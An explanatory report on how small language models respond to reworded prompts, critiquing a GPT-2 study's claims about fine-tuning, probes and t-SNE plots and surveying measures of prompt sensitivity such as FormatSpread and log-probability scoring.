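# How small language models cope with unfamiliar prompts, and whether their internal representations stay stable

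## Small models, prompts and the meaning of out of distribution

A small language model is a neural network that predicts text and has few enough parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. Users give it a prompt, which is text that the model continues. The same request can be worded in many ways, and a model that answers one wording correctly may fail on another. Research on this weakness examines whether rewording a prompt changes the model's answer and the vectors it computes to produce that answer. The vectors can change even when the answer stays the same.

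### What counts as small

Small language models have no agreed size limit. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets it at a few hundred million parameters, *Language Models for Code Optimization* (2025) at 1 billion and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) at 12 billion, with exceptions up to about 20 billion. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters, and The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) still calls it a small language model.

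Much of the variation in what counts as a small model comes from defining "small" by hardware. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) sets the limit at 8 gigabytes of memory, which holds 4 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Compression allows models with more parameters to fit within the same memory. Muse Glimmer would normally need over 55 gigabytes, but Meta reduced that to under 20 by storing each parameter in about 4 bits.

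In this report, a small language model is one with roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters, though this range is a convention. The parameter count also depends on which parameters are included. Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model for phones, has 5.1 billion parameters in total, but Google DeepMind lists it at 2.3 billion "effective" ones because the rest sit in look-up tables that require little computation.

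Such models are useful where a connection to a data centre is slow, costly or unwelcome. Voice assistants, text input and customer service, for instance, can use them without sending a user's words off the device. Google's *Gemma 4* reports that E2B and the somewhat larger E4B run offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a single-board hobby computer. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) dates the release to 2 April 2026 and names Gemma 4 as the foundation of the next Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones. Alibaba had released small Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on 2 March, according to ASCII.jp's *Qwen、8GB環境で動く軽量AIモデル OpenAIに迫る衝撃性能* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, followed on 30 November with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, presented in *Introducing Olmicro*.

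All three families have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and read the vectors inside the model. Ai2 also published Olmicro's training text. Researchers still use older models, above all GPT-2, which OpenAI released during 2019 in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other units from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, and information flows from earlier tokens to later ones.

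A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Gemma 4 E2B has 35 layers, so a 20-token prompt yields 700 hidden states. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used that state in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, instead averaged the top-layer hidden states of all the input tokens. This average includes the template's words, so it can change when the template changes even if the part that carries the meaning stays the same.

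### Giving the model a task

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples, or demonstrations, in front of the new case and leaves the model's weights alone. If $\pi(x, y)$ is a prompt template filled with a review $x$ and a label word $y$, a prompt with $k$ demonstrations is

$$\pi(x_1, y_1) \,\Vert\, \dots \,\Vert\, \pi(x_k, y_k) \,\Vert\, \pi(x_{\text{test}}, ?)$$

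where $\Vert$ joins the pieces with a line break and the question mark stands for the missing label. The model's continuation supplies the answer.

An instruction instead describes the task in words, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative." It works best with a model that has been further trained on requests and responses. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may be as likely to write a second instruction as an answer. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 in both base and instruction-trained versions.

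Fine-tuning changes the weights. The training procedure takes labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is small when the model gives the correct labels high probability. There are two ways to set this up. One adds a classification head, a small extra layer that turns a hidden state into one score per class, and the class with the highest score wins. The other trains the model to generate the label word itself. With a head, the label words no longer matter to the output: the head can only return one of its classes, whatever answer the template asks for. A generating model can write "positive" where the template called for "good", or write something that is neither. Anyone who compares a fine-tuned head with a prompted model is thus comparing two output formats along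 with two ways of learning.

A linear probe resembles a head but serves a different purpose. It is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the hidden states contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter. A researcher can train a new probe for each wording, which tests whether the classes are still separable, or carry one probe over unchanged, which tests whether they also lie where they did before.

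### One review under three templates

Raja and Vats give a compact example of how the text around an input can vary. The review reads "The movie was surprisingly emotional and beautifully directed." They placed it in three templates:

| Template | Text before the review | Text after the review | Label words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Review: | Sentiment: | positive, negative |
| Question and answer | Question: What is the sentiment of this review? | Answer: | positive, negative |
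| Good/bad | Review: | Label: | good, bad |

All three templates mean the same thing to a human reader, but for the model they differ in several ways at once. The question-and-answer template adds a question and quotation marks and changes the closing cue, while the good/bad template changes both the cue and the words the model has to produce. A drop in accuracy under either template therefore does not show which change caused it.

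The table also shows why the position of a change matters. Without demonstrations, the standard and good/bad prompts are identical up to the final cue, so their hidden states can differ only at the cue's tokens. When demonstrations with different label words come before the review, the hidden states at the review's tokens differ too.

### Kinds of prompt shift

A prompt shift is a change in wording or format that leaves the correct answer the same, or changes it in a known way. The following list runs roughly from the lightest intervention in the text to the heaviest, with the film review as the case:

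1. Typos, such as "suprisingly" for "surprisingly". A reader barely notices, but the tokenizer may cut the misspelt word into quite different pieces.
2. Separators and casing: "SENTIMENT -" in place of "Sentiment:", or a space where there was a line break.
3. Label words: "good" and "bad" for "positive" and "negative".
4. Paraphrase: "What did the reviewer think of the film?" instead of a question about sentiment.
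5. Demonstrations replaced by an instruction. The solved reviews disappear and a sentence about the task takes their place.
6. Another language, for the review, the template or both.

Haller and colleagues used software to build graded versions of some of these. They introduced one to five random character errors, or inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. They also had sentences translated into French and Spanish, and rearranged others into the inverted word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, which is grammatical but rare. Their set also includes negation, one of the shifts that change the answer in a known way, because it turns a true statement into a false one.

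The ranking describes how much of the text changes, not how much damage to expect. A stray symbol every five characters is a light edit by linguistic standards, but hardly any ordinary text looks like that.

### Three things a prompt can be outside of

"Out of distribution" means unlike the data in a particular reference set, so the term is only meaningful if that set is specified. Work on prompts could use any of three reference sets.

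The pre-training data is the text from which the model first learned to predict tokens. Haller and colleagues treat a statement as out of distribution when its form is rare in this text. The fine-tuning data is the much smaller set of labelled examples used in any later training. The evaluation prompts are the wordings a tester used to obtain a score.

Raja and Vats use the same abbreviation, OOD, for any template other than their standard one, but its meaning changes during their experiment. When they only prompt GPT-2, they have not trained it on any of the templates, so the good/bad template is OOD only in the sense that it differs from the evaluation's default wording. After they fine-tune GPT-2 on the standard template, the good/bad template is also outside the fine-tuning data. They do not test whether it is unusual relative to GPT-2's pre-training text.

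A prompt can easily belong to one of these sets and not another. Many web pages lay out text as "Question" and "Answer", so the question-and-answer template is probably familiar from pre-training, even to a model whose fine-tuning data contained only the standard template. If a company fine-tunes a model on internal forms full of its own codes, those codes are common in the fine-tuning data but may not occur anywhere in the pre-training data. Adding a scrambled prompt to the test suite puts it in the evaluation set but doesn't make it any more familiar to the model.

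There is some reason to expect errors when a prompt is unlike the training data. If it only falls outside the evaluation prompts, we lack evidence about how the model will do, but that alone is no reason to expect errors.

### Perplexity as a measure of distance

Fine-tuning data and evaluation prompts are usually available for inspection by the people who made them. Pre-training data mostly is not, since few developers publish it. Haller and colleagues therefore estimated the distance from it with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a text has $N$ tokens, and $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_N$ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of them in turn after the tokens before it, then

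$$\text{perplexity} = (q_1 \, q_2 \cdots q_N)^{-1/N} = e^{-(\ln q_1 + \ln q_2 + \dots + \ln q_N)/N}.$$

If a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, their product is 0.01, the average negative logarithm is $4.605 / 4 = 1.151$, and the perplexity is $e^{1.151}$, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If an odd spelling lowers the third probability from 0.1 to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0001 and the perplexity rises to 10.

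Pre-training raises the probability a model gives to its training text, so a model that has learned well should give high probabilities to similar text and low ones to dissimilar text. High perplexity therefore suggests that text is unfamiliar. Haller and colleagues took the idea of using perplexity as a proxy from earlier studies, including one by Gonen and colleagues (2023), which found that models did worse on prompts with higher perplexity.

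They could check the assumption on OLMo, an earlier Ai2 model family, because its pre-training corpus, Dolma, is public. They counted how often each run of six consecutive tokens in a statement occurs in Dolma, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. They did this for a set of simple true and false statements, in their original form and under each transformation, and compared the result for each version with the average perplexity OLMo 7B Instruct gave it. The correlation was −0.69, so versions whose token sequences were more common in Dolma tended to have lower perplexity.

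That correlation supports the proxy, though less firmly than the paper's phrase "highly correlated" might suggest. The test had 10 degrees of freedom, so it used twelve data points, each of which is a whole version of one dataset. It shows that perplexity can rank transformations by unfamiliarity, but gives little evidence about whether it can rank two individual prompts. Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so about half of the variation between versions remains unexplained. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.19 to −0.91, and this is probably too narrow because it treats light and heavy levels of the same noise as independent observations.

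Haller and colleagues also repeated their main analysis with the counts in place of perplexity, and true and false statements again became harder to tell apart as the text grew less familiar. They write that the decline was steeper with counts. This is true for a non-linear probe, where the standardised slope (ignoring the sign) was 0.91 with counts and 0.46 with perplexity. But for the method that reads the model's true-or-false answer from its output probabilities, the slope was steeper with perplexity, at 0.64 against 0.36. The perplexity slopes in this comparison also match the ones they report for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, while the count-based slopes come from OLMo, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

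Translation is the clearest case where perplexity is a misleading proxy for being out of distribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, French and Spanish versions of the statements had no measurably higher perplexity than the English originals, yet they reduced the separability of true and false statements more than the other transformations did. A likely explanation is that perplexity measures how predictable each token is from the text before it. Fluent French is predictable to a model trained on plenty of French, even if the training data states the particular fact only in English.

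Perplexity also depends on text length, because it averages over tokens. The odd spelling above made one token a hundred times less probable, which tripled the perplexity of a four-token text. In a 40-token text, the same drop would raise perplexity by only 12%. Changing a label word at the end of a long few-shot prompt can therefore barely change the perplexity, even though it changes the one thing the model has to produce.

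An instruction-tuned model's probabilities reflect both its pre-training and its later training, so a low perplexity may mean that a phrase was common in either. Using perplexity as a proxy also assumes that the model has learned its training text reasonably well. This assumption is least secure for the smallest models, but the check with Dolma used a model with 7 billion parameters. Ai2 also published Olmicro's training text, so researchers could now run the same count at 275 million parameters.

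## An experiment on three GPT-2 models and its limits

Raja and Vats ran a small experiment on three versions of GPT-2. They asked how few-shot prompting compares with fine-tuning on the same number of labelled examples, how well each copes with an unfamiliar template, and how stable the hidden states are when the prompt varies. Their main conclusion, that fine-tuning makes small models robust to rewording, is plausible, but the measurements support it much less than the paper suggests. They also don't establish how stable the hidden states are.

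Raja and Vats posted the paper in June 2025 with the comment "Accepted at ICML". ICML is a leading machine learning conference, but its site lists the paper only as a poster at a workshop called Methods and Opportunities at Small Scale.

### Design and results

The smallest of the three models, distilgpt2, is a compressed version of GPT-2 with 6 layers and about 82 million parameters. The other two are gpt2, with 12 layers, and gpt2-medium, with 24.

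For the main test, Raja and Vats drew 1,000 film reviews from the IMDb dataset, each labelled positive or negative. They used 800 for training and 200 for testing, with the same balance of labels in both sets. They scored the prompted models with a script that searched the output for a cue word such as "Sentiment" followed by a label word. They report giving both methods five labelled reviews, but the paper's appendix lists four demonstrations for the template test.

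| Model | Parameters | Prompting accuracy | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 82 million | 0.485 | 0.820 |
| gpt2 | 124 million | 0.495 | 0.855 |
| gpt2-medium | 355 million | 0.535 | 0.870 |

They then repeated the test with the standard, question-and-answer and good/bad templates. With prompting, each model's accuracy was about the same on the first two but fell sharply on the good/bad template. The drop was largest in gpt2-medium, while distilgpt2 was steadier. The fine-tuned models had seen only the standard template in training, yet their accuracy stayed high on all three. Raja and Vats concluded that fine-tuning lets models "internalize task semantics beyond surface form".

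They studied hidden states separately, on short synthetic prompts for tasks such as addition and sentiment. They trained linear probes to recognise the task and plotted the states in two dimensions. In a further test on synthetic tasks, accuracy rose as the number of demonstrations increased from one to five.

### Prompting at the level of guessing

Half of the test reviews are positive, so a coin toss would score about 50%. With 200 reviews, the standard error of such a score is

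$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The best prompting score, 53.5% for gpt2-medium, is one standard error above chance. Taken together, the three models gave 303 correct answers out of 600.

The paper presents the scores as a modest improvement with model size. However, the smallest and largest models' scores differ by only ten reviews, which is well within the noise.

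Scores at chance also undermine the result about templates. A model that ignores the review and always answers "positive" gets 50% under every template, so it looks perfectly steady. Raja and Vats tentatively attribute distilgpt2's steadiness to a weaker reliance on surface cues from pre-training, but the model scored 48.5%, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

The sharp drop on the good/bad template needs a different explanation. If gpt2-medium started near 53.5%, a sharp drop takes it clearly below chance. Failing to understand the reviews wouldn't by itself push a model below chance on a balanced test with two answers. Either gpt2-medium reverses the labels or it often writes something that counts as neither. The second seems more likely for a base model that has to produce particular words. That would be a failure of output format, and it wouldn't show whether the model had recognised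 the sentiment.

The scoring script can also score the wrong label, because it takes the last cue and label in the output. A base model may answer correctly and then invent another review with another label, which the script would score instead. Common text-generation software returns the prompt along with the continuation by default. If the output included the prompt and the model wrote no label, the script would score the label of the last demonstration.

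The prompts may also have been too long. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, and IMDb reviews average more than 200 words, so five reviews plus the test review would often exceed that limit. The paper doesn't say how it dealt with this. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) cut the number of demonstrations to two for short news items and one for encyclopedia entries to fit its prompts into GPT-2. It kept four for SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews. GPT-2 models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters averaged 58.9% and 61.0% accuracy on SST-2, so GPT-2 can do a little better than guessing at sentiment when the texts are short.

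Those averages had standard deviations of 7.8 and 13.2 points, which suggests another gap in the design. Raja and Vats report one score per model and don't describe repeating the test with other demonstrations, though the choice and order of demonstrations can matter as much as the template. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that reordering the same four demonstrations, with the template unchanged, moved GPT-3 2.7B's score on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%. For a newer 1-billion-parameter model, *Order Matters* (2025) reports standard deviations of roughly 1 to 4 points, depending on the dataset, when the order or choice of demonstrations changes. Even a real difference between two of Raja and Vats's templates could therefore be specific to the examples they used.

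### Five training reviews or 800

The fine-tuning scores are far above chance, and the gap between them and the prompting scores is too large to plausibly be sampling error. But it is hard to explain how five reviews could produce such high scores.

For comparison, *Additional Experiments Classifying the Sentiment of 50k IMDB Movie Reviews* reports 91.88% for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 after fine-tuning on the full IMDb dataset of 50,000 reviews, part of which serves as the test set. Raja and Vats report 85.5% for the same model. If they really used five reviews, training on thousands of times as much data improved the result by only about six percentage points.

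All three models scored between 82% and 87%, which is surprising for linear classifiers trained on only five reviews. The hidden states of gpt2 have 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier can separate almost any five points in such a space, whatever their labels. It can do so in infinitely many ways, most of which depend on incidental features of the five reviews, such as their length or the film's genre. Pre-training may make sentiment easier to find than this suggests, but one would still expect results to vary widely from one draw of five reviews to the next.

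A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning code used all 800 training reviews. Scores in the eighties would be unremarkable with that much data. The paper does not rule this out. It states the budget of five examples when it compares the two methods, but the section on templates says only that each model was fine-tuned on the standard prompt. It gives no learning rate, number of passes through the data or number of repeated runs. The notebook that Raja and Vats link to on an anonymous hosting service might show how many reviews were used. Until someone confirms the number, the gap of more than 30 points is weak evidence about which method makes better use of five examples.

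### Two templates that differ by one word

The fine-tuned models appear to have a classification head, which would mean they score a set of classes and never write a label word. The paper defines the prediction as the highest-scoring class, $\hat{y} = \arg\max f_\theta(\cdot)$, and uses the term "fine-tuned classifiers" in a caption.

This removes most of the difference between the standard and good/bad templates. In the prompting condition, the new label words appear in every demonstration and the model has to reproduce them. A fine-tuned classifier receives no demonstrations, so its two inputs for the same review differ only in the final cue, which changes from "Sentiment" to "Label". The classifier tolerates this change, but that isn't evidence that fine-tuning overcomes a change of label words, because the classifier was never tested with new ones.

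Even that difference might disappear in long reviews. Classification code often cuts inputs to a maximum length, usually by removing text from the end, where the cue is. If Raja and Vats did this, the standard and good/bad inputs were identical whenever a review exceeded the limit.

The question-and-answer template is a better test because it changes the text on both sides of the review, and the fine-tuned models coped with it. But it is a single rewording and leaves the review itself unchanged, so a classifier that had only learned to respond to "beautifully" and "boring" would also pass.

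### What the probes detect

Raja and Vats trained a linear probe to classify synthetic prompts by task (sentiment, addition or factual questions) using the model's averaged top-layer hidden states. Over ten random splits into training and test prompts, mean accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium. Guessing among three equally common tasks would give 33%.

The paper calls this "a consistent improvement with model scale", but gpt2 scored seven points lower than distilgpt2, which has fewer parameters. Three models would be weak evidence of a trend even if scores had risen steadily with size.

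They also trained a probe at every layer, but the paper reports these results inconsistently. The appendix says accuracy in gpt2-medium approached 90% in the final layers, while the main text gives 73% for the final layer. Both experiments averaged the hidden states in the same way, used the same kind of classifier and covered the same three tasks. The discrepancy of up to 17 points is larger than the 13-point difference between the best and worst models. For distilgpt2, the main text puts the peak in the middle layers. The appendix puts it around layers 5 and 6 and says accuracy flattens or declines after that, although the model has only six layers.

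A small set of prompts could produce figures this unsteady. The paper doesn't give the number of synthetic prompts, and the ten splits wouldn't make up for a small set because they reshuffle the same prompts. If each test set held ten prompts, one error would change that split's score by ten percentage points.

The more basic problem is that these probes don't measure stability. They test whether hidden states differ between tasks, while stability means that hidden states stay similar when a prompt is reworded. The hidden states for a review could change completely between two templates and still look nothing like those for "12 + 7", in which case the probe would remain accurate. Measuring stability would require comparing the hidden states of the same review under two templates, which Raja and Vats don't do. A classifier could also probably identify the task from the words alone, since addition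 prompts contain digits and film reviews don't. The paper doesn't probe the fine-tuned models either, so its claim that they internalise the task's meaning depends on their accuracy alone.

### Why t-SNE plots cannot measure stability

The remaining evidence about hidden states comes from t-SNE, a method for drawing points from a space with hundreds of dimensions on a flat page. It first converts distances into probabilities. For a point $x_i$, the chance of picking $x_j$ as its neighbour is

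$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The software sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. This number is called perplexity, but it doesn't measure how well a language model predicts text. The method averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ into a symmetric value $p_{ij}$, computes corresponding values $q_{ij}$ for points on the page, and moves those points to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

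A t-SNE plot loses much of the information about the original distances. If we add a constant $C$ to every squared distance, each exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels between numerator and denominator, so the plot doesn't change. Suppose two groups of points have a squared distance of 1 within groups and 9 between them. Points in different groups are then three times as far apart as points in the same group. If we add 1,000 to each squared distance, they are only 0.4% further apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters.

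Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce a perfectly clustered plot. They also prove that two datasets with almost identical distances between points can produce completely different plots. The researchers construct these worst cases on purpose, and they cite earlier proofs that t-SNE does display clusters that are well separated in the data. A t-SNE plot can therefore suggest a pattern worth testing, but it can't show how strong the pattern is.

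t-SNE plots can also fail to show whether representations stay stable. Suppose a new template adds the same vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden state of every review. All distances between reviews stay the same, so separate t-SNE plots for the old and new templates could be identical. But every score from a sentiment probe trained on the old template, with weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, would shift by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, and if the shift is large enough, the probe would put all reviews in one class. Drawing both templates in one plot doesn't solve this, because Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) demonstrates that the distance between clusters in a t-SNE plot may mean nothing.

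Distill also shows that at a perplexity of 2, a plot of 500 random points from a 100-dimensional cloud seems to contain dramatic clusters. Raja and Vats used perplexities of 3 and 5. The documentation for scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used implementation, suggests values between 5 and 50, and the value must be smaller than the number of points. The low settings may therefore be another sign that the set of prompts was small.

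Repeating the plot would help only partly. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports tests of UMAP, a related method, on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs each. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a featureless cloud of points, the runs were nearly identical, but all showed dense and sparse areas that reflected only noise.

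The paper's two sets of plots show how easily such plots can be used to support opposite conclusions. In the first set, which covers four tasks at a perplexity of 5, Raja and Vats describe distilgpt2's clusters as compact and well separated and gpt2-medium's as blending smoothly into one another. In the second, which covers three tasks at a perplexity of 3, they describe distilgpt2's clusters as partly overlapping and gpt2-medium's as tight and distinct. Each description may fit its own plots, but the paper concludes from the first set that larger models separate tasks less visibly and takes the second as confirmation that they separate them better.

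### A design that would answer the question

In the study, GPT-2 models trained as sentiment classifiers scored 82% to 87% on 200 film reviews, while prompting the same models did no better than guessing. The classifiers also held up under two changes to the text around the review. These results give someone who has labelled reviews and needs a small classifier a reason to train one, but they don't show how many reviews that takes.

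A stronger experiment would start with a task that the prompted model can do, because a model at chance can't show whether its performance survives a change of prompt. For the GPT-2 family, the texts and demonstrations would have to be short enough to fit into the context window. The researcher would vary the cue and the label words separately: "Sentiment" with "positive", "Sentiment" with "good", "Label" with "positive" and "Label" with "good". Comparing the model's probabilities for the two label words would avoid the parsing problem. Testing on short excerpts from all 25,000 reviews in IMDb's standard test set would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to about 0.3 for a model near chance.

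Fine-tuning would need two versions, one with a classification head and one that generates the label word, because only the second has the same output problem as a prompted model. Fine-tuning and prompting should receive the same examples, over many random draws of five examples and of 800.

The researcher would run each review through every template, before and after fine-tuning, and save the hidden states at every layer. The researcher could then train a sentiment probe on the standard template, test it on the other templates without retraining, and use CKA to compare the overall arrangement of the reviews. Raja and Vats suggest CKA for future work. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) describes a related design for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Its researchers modeled how the hidden states for a set of stories change when the prompt asks about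 emotion instead of topic, then replaced the emotion prompt with three paraphrases. On stories not used in the fitting, the results closely tracked those for the original wording, except in the earliest layers.

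## Measuring prompt sensitivity from a model's answers

The most direct way to measure a model's prompt sensitivity, from its answers alone, is to give it the same questions under several templates, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the marks across templates. The result depends on how the researcher summarises the marks, because an average can hide most of the changes. It also depends on how the software marks answers, and some researchers argue that better marking would remove most of the reported sensitivity.

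### Five measures on one table

The table below gives invented scores for one model's answers to ten questions under four templates, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
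| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If $A_j$ is the accuracy under template $j$, the range is the gap between the best and the worst template:

$$\max_j A_j - \min_j A_j = 60 - 50 = 10 \text{ points}.$$

The standard deviation uses all $T$ templates instead of the two extremes. The mean accuracy $\bar A$ is 57.5%, so

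$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(A_j-\bar A)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 2.5^2 + 7.5^2}{3}} = 5 \text{ points}.$$

Worst-template accuracy is simply the lowest value, 50%. It matters most to a developer who can't control how users word their requests.

The range, the standard deviation and worst-template accuracy are all calculated from the bottom row of the table, so they miss changes that cancel out. Templates 1 and 2 both score 60%, but four of the ten marks differ between them. When template 2 replaces template 1, the model gets questions 5 and 6 wrong instead of right, and questions 7 and 8 right instead of wrong.

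The share of questions whose correctness never changes does show this, and it is 50% here because the model always gets questions 1 to 3 right and 9 and 10 wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also counts the questions that a model gets right under every wording (30% in the table) and under at least one (80%). It treats the higher figure as an estimate of what the model knows. That makes sense for open questions, where lucky guesses are rare. But on a question with two options, random guessing under four templates produces at least one correct answer 94% of the time.

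Scoring answers only as right or wrong also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2025) proposes a measure for text classification that compares the predictions themselves across rephrasings of a prompt.

Rank correlation applies when the aim is to compare models. Suppose the model in the table is model A, and three others take the same test:

| Model | Template 1 | Rank | Template 2 | Rank |
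|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 | 60% | 2 |
| B | 50% | 3 | 70% | 1 |
| C | 70% | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 40% | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $K$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0+4+4+0)}{4 \times 15} = 0.2,$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. With more than two templates, researchers usually average $\rho$ over all pairs. The measure is coarse for a handful of models: if two neighbours out of four swap places, $\rho$ drops from 1 to 0.8, even if only a tenth of a point separated them.

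### How FormatSpread searches for the range

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines the range across equivalent formats as the "spread" and introduces FormatSpread, a tool that estimates it by changing only the formatting. In the tool's grammar, a template is a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The tool can change the descriptor's casing, the separator, the space between fields and the numbering of options, but it keeps the wording of the descriptors and the order of the fields. Sclar and colleagues also kept the demonstrations and their order fixed.

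Testing even this small set of 320 formats on all 2,500 test questions would take 800,000 answers. Sclar and colleagues instead used Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many options. For each format, the software keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats get more tests, but barely tested ones still get an occasional try because their distributions are wide. Halfway through its allotted tests, the software starts choosing the lowest draw to find the worst format. With 5% of the full search, this method came within 2 accuracy points of the true range.

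Across 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. The models included LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, both small by the convention used here. On some tasks the gap was far wider, reaching 76 points for the larger LLaMA-2-13B and, in a separate search over 320 formats, 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B. On a task that sorts short passages by type of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

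Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-7B or Falcon-7B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time.

Adding templates can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges from studies with different numbers of templates are not comparable. Sclar and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 formats increased the expected range by at least five points for about 17% of tasks. A search for extremes shows the best and worst results a user could get, but the standard deviation over randomly chosen templates is closer to the difference a user would typically notice.

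### How an output becomes a mark

All these measures start from a table of ones and zeros, and evaluation software has three common ways of filling it in.

With log-probability scoring, the model doesn't write anything. The software fills the template up to the answer cue, appends one of the options, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens:

$$s(a) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

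where $q$ is the prompt and $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of option $a$. It repeats this for every option and takes the one with the highest score as the model's answer. An option can be a full text or just a letter such as "B".

This method works even with a base model that would never produce a tidy answer, but the score depends on wording as well as knowledge. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in to make sugar. A model gives the two words of "carbon dioxide" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.27 together, and gives "oxygen" 0.1, so it is marked right. If the test had used "CO2 gas" instead and the model gave that phrase a probability of 0.005, it would be marked wrong, even though its knowledge of plants was the same.

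Long options also have an automatic disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total. Some software therefore divides the score by the option's length, which changes the results again. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter English model for *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* and tested it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 71.6% with raw log-probabilities, 66.6% after dividing by the number of characters and 65.7% after dividing by the number of tokens. It scored 33.1% on the harder task of writing an answer that exactly matched the reference. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points. Part of that gain is automatic, because choosing the highest-scoring paraphrase can only help the correct option.

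With text matching, the model writes an answer and the software checks it for an expected string. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, shows how much the matching rule affects scores. Primus-Merged, a security model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when its whole output had to match the correct letter. The same outputs scored 80.0% when only the beginning had to match, because the model usually gave the letter first and then kept writing.

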